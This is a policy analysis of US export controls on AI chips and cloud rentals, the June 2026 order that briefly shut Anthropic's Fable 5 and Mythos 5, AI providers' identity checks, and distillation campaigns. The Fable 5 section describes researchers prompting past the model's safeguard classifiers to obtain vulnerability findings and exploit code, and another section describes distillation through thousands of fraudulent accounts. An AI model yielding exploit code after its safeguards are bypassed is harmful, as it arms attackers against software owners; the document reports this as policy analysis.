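| One Chinese company rents 700 H100s at one site | 11.2 million | No |
| It rents 800 at one site | 12.8 million | Yes |
| It rents 400 at each of two linked sites | 12.8 million | Yes |
| It rents 400 at each of two sites with separate networks | 6.4 million at each | No |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 each at one site | 6.4 million each, 12.8 million together | Unclear |

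Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator must count separate restricted customers together. This matters most to the hyperscalers, whose clouds connect many sites and serve many customers, because they could easily cross the limit if BIS counted all their restricted customers together. An operator with fewer than 750 H100s, or the equivalent, across its entire network cannot reach the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the chips that serve restricted customers from the rest.

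Because of how the rule counts chips, a Chinese company could get around the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. None of the providers would cross the threshold or know about the others. The 3,500 chips would be hard to use for training one large model, because they would have to exchange data constantly, but they would work quite well for answering users' requests.

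A data centre can also cross the threshold without buying anything. Suppose a Norwegian operator lawfully imported 2,000 H100s and rents 700 to a Chinese company, which then asks for 100 more. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator needs a licence although no chip has moved. This applies even if the operator bought its chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. US export rules normally exempt products made abroad with only a small share of American parts, but a company cannot use that exemption for a server containing Nvidia chips if it knows of the prohibited use.

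### The customers of a customer

A cloud company usually knows little about its customers' customers, and BIS has made this risky. BIS explains in the introduction to the rule that the licence requirement also covers a data centre whose customer is not itself restricted but trains or helps train models for a restricted company, or provides models to it.

If a Singaporean software firm rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to run a model for a Chinese bank, the data centre may need a licence, because the bank is a restricted company even though the firm is not. To find out, the data centre would have to learn who uses the firm's model and how much of the rented capacity serves them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to rewrite contracts with their customers, who may in turn have to rewrite contracts with their own customers. Katten recommends that operators obtain a statement of what each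 customer will use the chips for, ban resale to restricted countries, and reserve the right to audit, suspend or drop a customer.

These contract terms matter for the rival-information test. A developer that rents capacity abroad from a rival cloud company might have to reveal which foreign companies buy its models and how much they use. It could instead sign an assurance that it has no restricted customers, which would reveal much less, but the cloud company might not accept that, since it would be the one needing the licence.

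### When missing information counts as knowledge

An ordinary knowledge standard gives suppliers a reason not to ask awkward questions. US export rules, like the 2024 proposal, already weaken that incentive by counting awareness of a high probability of prohibited use as knowledge. The November rule goes further by requiring a supplier to obtain "sufficient information" about how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including how it identifies direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies from the restricted countries. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping or obtain a licence.

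BIS also expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). When a supplier ships without a licence, it must inform the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would require one. The audit trail therefore consists mainly of identity records and notices. The rule doesn't require data centres to log what customers do with the chips, although an operator will need some record of how much capacity it gave each customer.

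BIS leaves suppliers to decide what is "sufficient", rather than listing particulars such as addresses and telephone numbers, as the 2024 proposal for cloud companies had done. That flexibility could spare a small operator some paperwork, but a cautious supplier may demand more than BIS would. The presumption also treats an operator that cannot answer the same as one that refuses to. A new neocloud without a screening programme might have no Chinese customers and still find that nobody will sell it chips. The easiest defence is probably small size, since an operator planning a data centre of 300 H100s, with no links to others, can show that it could not cross the threshold even if it rented them all to one Chinese company.

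### The 90-day deadline

The rule also covers rentals that began before it. A data centre already providing a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that applying by that date is not enough, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide.

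BIS also did not define "significant", although WilmerHale thinks the agency had the 12 million threshold in mind (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. It is therefore unclear whether an operator that misses the date breaks the law or only risks losing access to new American chips.

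BIS maintains that its 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" already required a licence where a restricted company bought the chips or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning it used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, a Chinese company renting 400 of a data centre's 600 H100s would be under the new threshold but covered by the older rule. BIS encourages companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

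Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks them as a retroactive ban. BIS has an argument, since a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant is in a fairly ordinary sense built "for" that tenant. But BIS had told companies in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was outside the rules, and it did not withdraw those opinions when it wrote the 2023 restriction. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before reporting themselves.

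### Shipments to five countries

The second licence requirement applies to anyone sending covered chips, or servers containing them, to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that buyers there will divert chips to prohibited users. It will judge each application partly by the country's export controls and cooperation with the bureau. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

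Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. The lists probably differ because BIS also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, which Morrison Foerster mentions separately from the five new ones.

No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS detailed product information by the first business day of the month after each transaction. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exclusion depends on where a company is headquartered, not on its size, so an American neocloud qualifies as readily as Amazon. How much the exclusion helps the hyperscalers depends on whom they compete with in these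 markets.

The exclusion covers only shipments of chips. WilmerHale notes that the rental licence has no exception for data centres that American companies operate. Microsoft would therefore need a licence to rent 800 H100s in Singapore to a Chinese company, even though its supplier had needed none to deliver them. The rule appears not to cover chips that have never left the United States, such as those a Chinese company rents in Virginia, because the licence applies to an export, a re-export or a transfer inside a foreign country. The 2024 proposal would at least have made the provider identify that customer.

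The five governments have their own reasons to cooperate. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

### The AI Diffusion Rule that it replaced

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to control the global spread of advanced chips. That rule would have required a licence to send them to any country, with exceptions, and capped how much computing power many countries could receive. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), exporters could have shipped freely to 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany. A small-order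 exception would have let any one recipient elsewhere, outside the most sensitive countries, obtain up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Large cloud companies from the United States or certain allied countries could apply to become "universal validated end users", which let them build data centres anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries under a single authorisation. Each had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and allied or partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Companies from other countries could apply only for national authorisations, each limited to specified locations and a maximum size.

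Under the exemption test, this scheme clearly favoured large American and allied clouds over rivals from elsewhere. The universal status was most useful to a company building in many countries at once, and a hyperscaler had the staff to apply for it, but it also limited where such a company could expand. A small cloud company with one foreign data centre might not have needed the status, because it could buy 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exception.

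The chipmakers' trade association, SIA (2025), complained to BIS that the scheme imposed licensing and country quotas on mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how many they bought. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which had yet to take practical effect. According to Holland & Knight, the formal repeal removed the universal status, the small-order exception and the special treatment of the 18 allies. This leaves most of the world with fewer restrictions than the Biden administration had planned, but a start-up in Malaysia may face more, because without the small-order exception it appears to need a licence for a single server of eight H100s.

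### Whether BIS had the power to do it

The bureau's legal authority is disputed partly because of its own earlier advice. WilmerHale quotes it as having said that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports of goods, software and technology. It had also pressed for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as expanding the bureau's authority to cover remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS itself thought it needed the change.

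BIS now calls the rental control "a logical extension of existing controls". The control formally regulates hardware, because the licence attaches to a chip already subject to export rules, and those rules have long depended partly on how a buyer will use a product. On this reasoning, BIS has only added one more prohibited use for the chips and has not begun to regulate cloud services as such.

The argument is strong when an exporter ships a chip knowing that a Chinese company will rent it. It is much weaker for the Norwegian operator that already owns its chips and accepts a larger order from an existing customer, because the operator is only providing a service. The argument there depends mostly on the claim that this service is a "transfer" of the chip, and a court might well reject that claim while upholding the control on new shipments. The rule would then still slow the growth of rentals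 to Chinese companies, but operators could keep renting out the chips they already had.

Government departments also seem to have disagreed about the rule. BIS (2026) states in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is strange for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale reads the statement as a sign of a split over whether to issue the rule.

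Congress could settle whether BIS can require a licence by passing the bill. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reported that the House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by an overwhelming majority, but it has not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again. The deadline for existing rentals falls about six weeks later, so many operators will probably have to decide whether to apply for a licence before the question is settled.

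## The June 2026 order that shut two Anthropic models to everyone

On 12 June 2026, five months before the November rule on rented chips, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

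### From release to recall and back

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same model with different protections. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers (smaller AI systems) that blocked requests resembling a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations to find and repair holes in software before attackers found them. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits such holes better than all but the most skilled human experts. The public release therefore depended on Fable 5's safeguards, because a user who got past all of them would have had roughly the same tool as Glasswing members.

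Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the release. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models that day and left its others running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

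Talks followed almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to allow Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations without a licence, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, announcing on X that the models no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

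Anthropic made concessions in return. Spencer Fane lists three commitments from Lutnick's last letter: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique behind the dispute in over 99% of cases, but it flags more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests.

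### Two accounts of the reason

Both sides trace the dispute to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power and sells its models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The fullest account of the government's side comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described a grave flaw that a trusted partner had demonstrated. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Lutnick's letter instead emphasized the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In July a House committee member asked Jeffrey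 Kessler, who heads BIS, about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tried the exploit from Amazon's report on eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

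The two sides disagree more about what Amazon's finding implied than about the finding itself. If weaker models can do the same thing, blocking Fable 5 kept nothing new from attackers. The government could reply that a gap in the safeguards is worrying because of the abilities they guard, whatever Amazon got through it. But it has not published an evaluation showing that anyone found more. Kessler told the committee that such assessments belong to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested both its old and its new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong, which fits poorly with an emergency order. Whether Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw remains disputed.

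### How using a model became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS had stopped Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China this way in April 2025, according to the National Law Review. The June letter cited a BIS rule against supplying military intelligence services in certain countries, and a power in the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used that power before.

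The ban on foreign nationals using the models inside the United States relies on the idea of a "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a colleague who is a French citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to France. Lutnick's letter extended the rule to letting the colleague use an AI model.

Rozenshtein considers three things the order could have treated as exports. The model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and none of its ordinary users. A model's answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use something already controlled, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking some answers, but hardly ordinary ones such as a translated menu. The third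 possibility is that any use of the model is an export, which is how Anthropic understood the order.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that reading is a stretch. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. A Fable user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or code. The government would probably reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's outputs. The essay counters that the rules exclude compiled programs from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. This is a good argument about the text of the rules, but it is less comfortable for Anthropic, which has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese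 developers of extracting its models' abilities on a large scale.

The geographical reach was also new. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, yet the letter barred Canadians and Britons along with Russians. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepts that fears of foreign intelligence services had some factual basis but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds. It also notes that BIS's older opinions exempting cloud computing were still on the bureau's website.

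Lutnick's letter never appeared in the Federal Register, and Kessler testified that other departments had not reviewed it because no such review was required. Four House members, two from each party, had already asked whether the Commerce Department skipped the public notice and consultation that the Export Control Reform Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. In their letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked whether BIS had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

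Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The claim of existential harm is hard to fully believe, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's earlier models still worked. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

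### What Anthropic would have had to know about each user

To comply without shutting out everyone, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship, which online services rarely ask for. They usually know a user's rough location from the internet address, but that often doesn't match the user's citizenship.

| User | Apparent location | Licence needed under the 12 June letter? |
|---|---|---|
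| US citizen in Ohio | United States | No |
| Indian citizen in Texas with US permanent residence | United States | No |
| Canadian in Seattle on a work visa | United States | Yes |
| Canadian in Toronto working for a Californian firm | Canada | Yes |
| US citizen in Paris | France | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the order applied to an American using the models in Paris, because Anthropic described it as a ban on foreign nationals, while Reuters reported that it also suspended exports to destinations worldwide. If sending an answer to Paris is an export, American citizenship may not exempt the user. A cautious company would therefore have had to check both citizenship and location.

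The 2024 proposal for cloud companies would not have supplied the missing fact, since it would have treated the Canadian in Seattle as a US person. Checking driving licences would not have been enough either, because states also issue them to foreign residents. Anthropic would have needed a passport or a permanent resident card, and some way of matching it to the person at the keyboard. Many Americans have neither document. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. At the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of 20 minutes per customer, checking even 100 million of them by hand would take 33 million hours, a year's work for about 17,000 people. Software could do most of the checks far faster, but not in 90 minutes, and some people would need time to find their documents.

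Business accounts are also difficult because a company formed in the United States is not a foreign person, but some of its employees may be. Anthropic can see which company's account a request comes from but does not know who typed it. The company would have to find out each employee's status, keep foreign persons away from the model, and sign a statement that it had done so. Firms that handle controlled technology already have to watch which foreign employees see it, but a typical software company does not.

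Even a company willing to comply might not know everywhere it used the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises clients to look for it in sales platforms, coding tools, autonomous agents and any software that automatically switches to the newest version. An American employee may have set up such a tool for an office in Bangalore.

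Resale lengthened the chain, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 through their clouds. Each would have had to put the question to its customers, who would have had to put it to theirs. In the example of the chemist whose question passes through a software firm, Anthropic would have depended on a statement from the chemist's employer, which had no contract with Anthropic. A false answer anywhere along the chain could have exposed Anthropic to penalties.

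With a week or two of notice, Anthropic might have kept the models running for a few customers who could vouch for all their users. It had 90 minutes, so switching everything off was the only safe course. The shutdown also made the disruption caused by the order obvious to every customer, and Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it may have served a political purpose. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to another law-firm commentary on Mondaq.

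The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by making access depend on organisation instead of nationality. Lutnick exempted the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees", along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic then had to know only which organisation an account belonged to, which a contract can show, and whether that organisation was on the list.

### The trusted partners and everyone else

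An annex to the letter listed the exempt organisations. There were more than 100, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. All were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) noted at the time that they had not been publicly named.

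Press accounts of the letter don't mention any criteria for choosing the organizations on the list, beyond Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor reported that officials worried about a Glasswing member with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That is a reason to exclude one firm, but it does not explain why a hospital in Ohio might be on the list and one in Ontario could not be.

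Allies lost the most during those weeks. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when they were shut off. Glasswing members abroad lost a tool for defending their systems, while the American members on Lutnick's list got it back. Between 26 and 30 June, a Canadian working for a listed company could use Mythos 5, but Legion's Canadian developers could not use Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards.

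Anthropic chose the original Glasswing members itself. The programme began in April with about 50 businesses and organisations, and administration officials opposed the company's plan to admit more, according to Tangermann's *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*. India had no members at first, and its software trade association, Nasscom, reportedly wrote to Anthropic to argue that Indian companies maintain code used around the world. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in June the company extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. Outsiders could lobby Anthropic to join, but foreign organisations had no obvious way to do the same with the Commerce Department.

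Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to Glasswing, so they had early access to a tool that most smaller cloud providers lacked. Any lasting benefit would depend on how long such access lists stay closed.

### OpenAI's limited release

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI also released its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group, though it had planned to offer them to everyone. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to begin with a few partners, and calls this the first such request before a launch.

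OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were participating and expected to open the models to everyone within weeks. The limits applied to all three models, including Luna, the cheapest. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position, and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

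Sources differ on how much say the government had in choosing OpenAI's partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told officials who was taking part. Axios described the partners as government-approved, and the National Law Review says OpenAI reportedly agreed to let officials approve certain customers. If those reports are right, the government had partial control over the choice of partners, much as it did with Lutnick's list, but without a licence requirement or a threat of prosecution. OpenAI also did not have to withdraw a product it was already selling, as Anthropic did.

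### The order of 2 June and the rules that apply now

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed to promise a gentler approach. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, told several departments to design a voluntary framework for advanced models within 60 days, that is by 1 August. The main steps are these:

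1. Officials develop classified tests of how well models carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

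Trump's order classes a model by what it can do, rather than by computing power as Egan and Heim's threshold does. This is closer to the danger, but outsiders cannot work out how a model will be classed because the tests are secret. The order does not address identity checks for ordinary users. It asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. If these institutions get covered models, early access would not go only to large companies.

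Under Section 3 of the order, which contains the framework, nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Lutnick's letter relied on export-control law, so it did not strictly contradict this, but it made it harder to believe that the framework was "voluntary". In July, House Democrat Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure.

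Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have needed no export licence since 30 June. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane. Mythos 5 nevertheless remained limited to approved American institutions into July, while Anthropic negotiated with officials over access for its partners abroad.

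By November, Anthropic was vetting customers itself. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one model with different safeguards, and gives Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its Cyber Verification Program. Each organisation's tier determines which security work it may do with the model. Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur that says it has more than 3,500 employees, announced on 21 November that it had gained access but did not disclose its tier.

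## Identity checks that OpenAI and Anthropic run themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic ask some of their ordinary customers for a passport or driving licence. OpenAI began doing so in April 2025 and Anthropic in April 2026, both before Lutnick's order of June 2026. Anthropic also vets the organisations that want Mythos 5.2. The 2024 proposal for cloud companies would have required providers to identify every foreign customer before opening an account, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic check only some customers and choose when to do so.

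### OpenAI's verified organisations

OpenAI introduced "Verified Organization" status to let developers unlock its most advanced models through the API. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), someone from the organisation had to show a government identity document from a supported country, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its usage policies, but it did not tell IT Brew which threats it had in mind. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the scheme a "baby step" and warned of a false sense of security. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* speculates that OpenAI may also have wanted to shut out developers in hostile countries and to tie each developer to a single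 organisation, which would make the organisation easier to vet.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* contains the current rules, which cover more than the newest models. OpenAI may ask for a business check, an identity check or both, depending on the product. Advertisers need only the business check.

For that check, a customer gives its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address and contact details, and a description of its activities or what it wants from OpenAI. OpenAI may also request a tax or registration number, official documents, and evidence that the person filling in the form is authorized to act for the company. It may compare the answers with business registers and tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening", though it does not explain what would count as a risk.

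OpenAI's identity check requires an original, physical document, such as a passport, driving licence or residence permit, and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI refuses scans, photocopies and digital licences. One person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who attempt more. This is stricter than the 90-day limit in 2025, which would have let a freelance developer verify several clients in a year.

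A customer that fails the check keeps its existing access. Passing does not guarantee more access, because some products need a separate review, and approval for one product may not carry over to another.

### Anthropic's checks through Persona

Anthropic hired Persona, an identity-checking company that also verifies ages for ChatGPT. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* describes the first version, in which a user submitted a government photo ID and a selfie. A user might see the request when trying to use "certain capabilities", during routine checks of the platform, or as part of other safety measures. A spokesperson mentioned a small number of cases in which activity looked fraudulent or abusive. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* pointed out that Anthropic had not named the capabilities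 or said how long Persona would keep the documents.

A new privacy policy, in force from 8 July, allows Anthropic to collect an ID scan, a selfie and a "facial geometry template", a set of measurements that software derives from a photograph of a face. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) drew attention to the privacy concerns. Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, replied that the checks applied to a small group whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and let them appeal instead of being suspended, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Consumers may refuse, but Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* found it unclear whether they would then face extra filters or lose access.

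Techzine reported that that policy did not apply to people using Claude through Team, Enterprise or API accounts. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, at first mentioned only individuals. By November 2026 it described a separate process for organisations, which must give a legal name, an address and a registration number, along with the photo ID of the person acting for them. Anthropic limits both kinds of check to "a few use cases". It does not specify whether these include API accounts, but a customer with a company registration number is more likely to be using the API or an Enterprise account than a personal chatbot subscription.

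Persona collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic sets the rules for their use and retention, and its staff can open a record on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but they do not copy the images. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data and to share it only with its fraud-prevention partners or in response to valid legal demands. Anthropic therefore does not have to build the kind of secure store that small hosting companies feared having to build in 2024. The arrangement also means that one company holds identity documents for users of several large services.

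Some users distrust Persona in particular. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance-software company Palantir, has invested in Persona through his venture fund. The messaging platform Discord dropped a plan to use Persona after its users objected. Security researchers had also found a copy of Persona's website code exposed on servers authorised for US government use. Persona fixed the problem and denied working with federal agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security.

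### A small firm meets both checks

Suppose a six-person company in Leeds sells software that reads invoices for accountants. The software sends each invoice to an older OpenAI model, and the founder wants to switch to a newer one that OpenAI offers only to verified organisations.

The founder starts with the business form. The firm trades under a name that differs from its registered name, so entering the wrong one could be enough to fail. The founder then photographs a passport and takes a selfie. If the founder has already verified an earlier company, someone else at the firm must do this part. Anthropic estimates that its similar check for individuals takes less than five minutes, and neither company mentions a fee. The check therefore takes little time or money for a customer whose papers are in order.

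OpenAI may approve the firm, ask for more information or decline. If it declines, it notifies the founder without detailing its reasons, and it says its staff cannot manually override the result. The founder can retry or appeal only if the notice offers that option. The firm's product keeps working on the older model, but this protection is limited because developers retire old models and competitors may already have the new one.

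The founder might turn to Anthropic instead. If the firm fails an identity check there, perhaps because of a blurred photograph, it gets several more attempts and can then ask Anthropic's staff to review the case. A ban is more serious, since the invoice software would stop working for every accountant who uses it. Anthropic has an appeal form for bans and a team that investigates, but it does not commit to a deadline, and for a firm of six, a correct decision after three weeks could come too late.

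| Point in the process | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a check | Asking for certain products, models or features | Certain capabilities, routine checks, or signs of fraud or abuse |
| What the business gives | Legal name, address, activities or intended use; other records on request | Legal name, address, registration number |
| What its representative gives | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie, if the product needs an identity check | Physical ID, sometimes a selfie |
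| After a failed check | Old access continues; a retry only if offered | Several attempts, then a request to staff |
| Human review | No manual override | Staff can review the record |

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have required cloud providers to explain how a legitimate customer who failed a check could seek redress. Anthropic's process roughly meets that requirement, but OpenAI's meets it only for customers whose notice offers an appeal.

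### Valid documents that failed

Users complained about OpenAI's scheme in several threads on its developer forum in the spring of 2025. In one, *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a user who had failed once could not get a working link to try again. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that the company had probably already refused the organisation on "internal trust criteria" and did not yet support retries. They invited anyone who suspected a mistake to write in for a manual review.

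Another user, in *Organization could not be verified*, had a valid ID with a slightly old photograph. The system rejected it twice and then locked the user out, which the user feared would damage a product that depended on the API. Someone else in that thread reported that verification succeeded after OpenAI reset the process. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a customer who had paid since the first day paid accounts existed failed the check, then found the organisation verified without doing anything more. Others gave up, and one cancelled a recurring payment.

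These stories are not enough to estimate an error rate, because people whose checks went smoothly seldom post about it and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the documents. The reset is better evidence than the complaints, because OpenAI reopened at least one refusal and the customer then passed. In 2025 a refused customer could ask for a manual review, but OpenAI now rules out manual overrides. It may have made the automatic check more accurate since then, but it has not published figures to show this.

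### Distillation through false accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic both justify identity checks broadly, as protection against fraud and misuse. The most detailed argument for checking customers is about distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects when a competitor distills Claude through accounts that hide who is behind them.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running distillation campaigns. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

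| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and work that combines many tools |

The average is nearly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Few individual prompts would look suspicious either. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which is harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The unauthorised resellers that supplied much of this access also mixed in requests from unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

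Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It connected some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic published a summary rather than the records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

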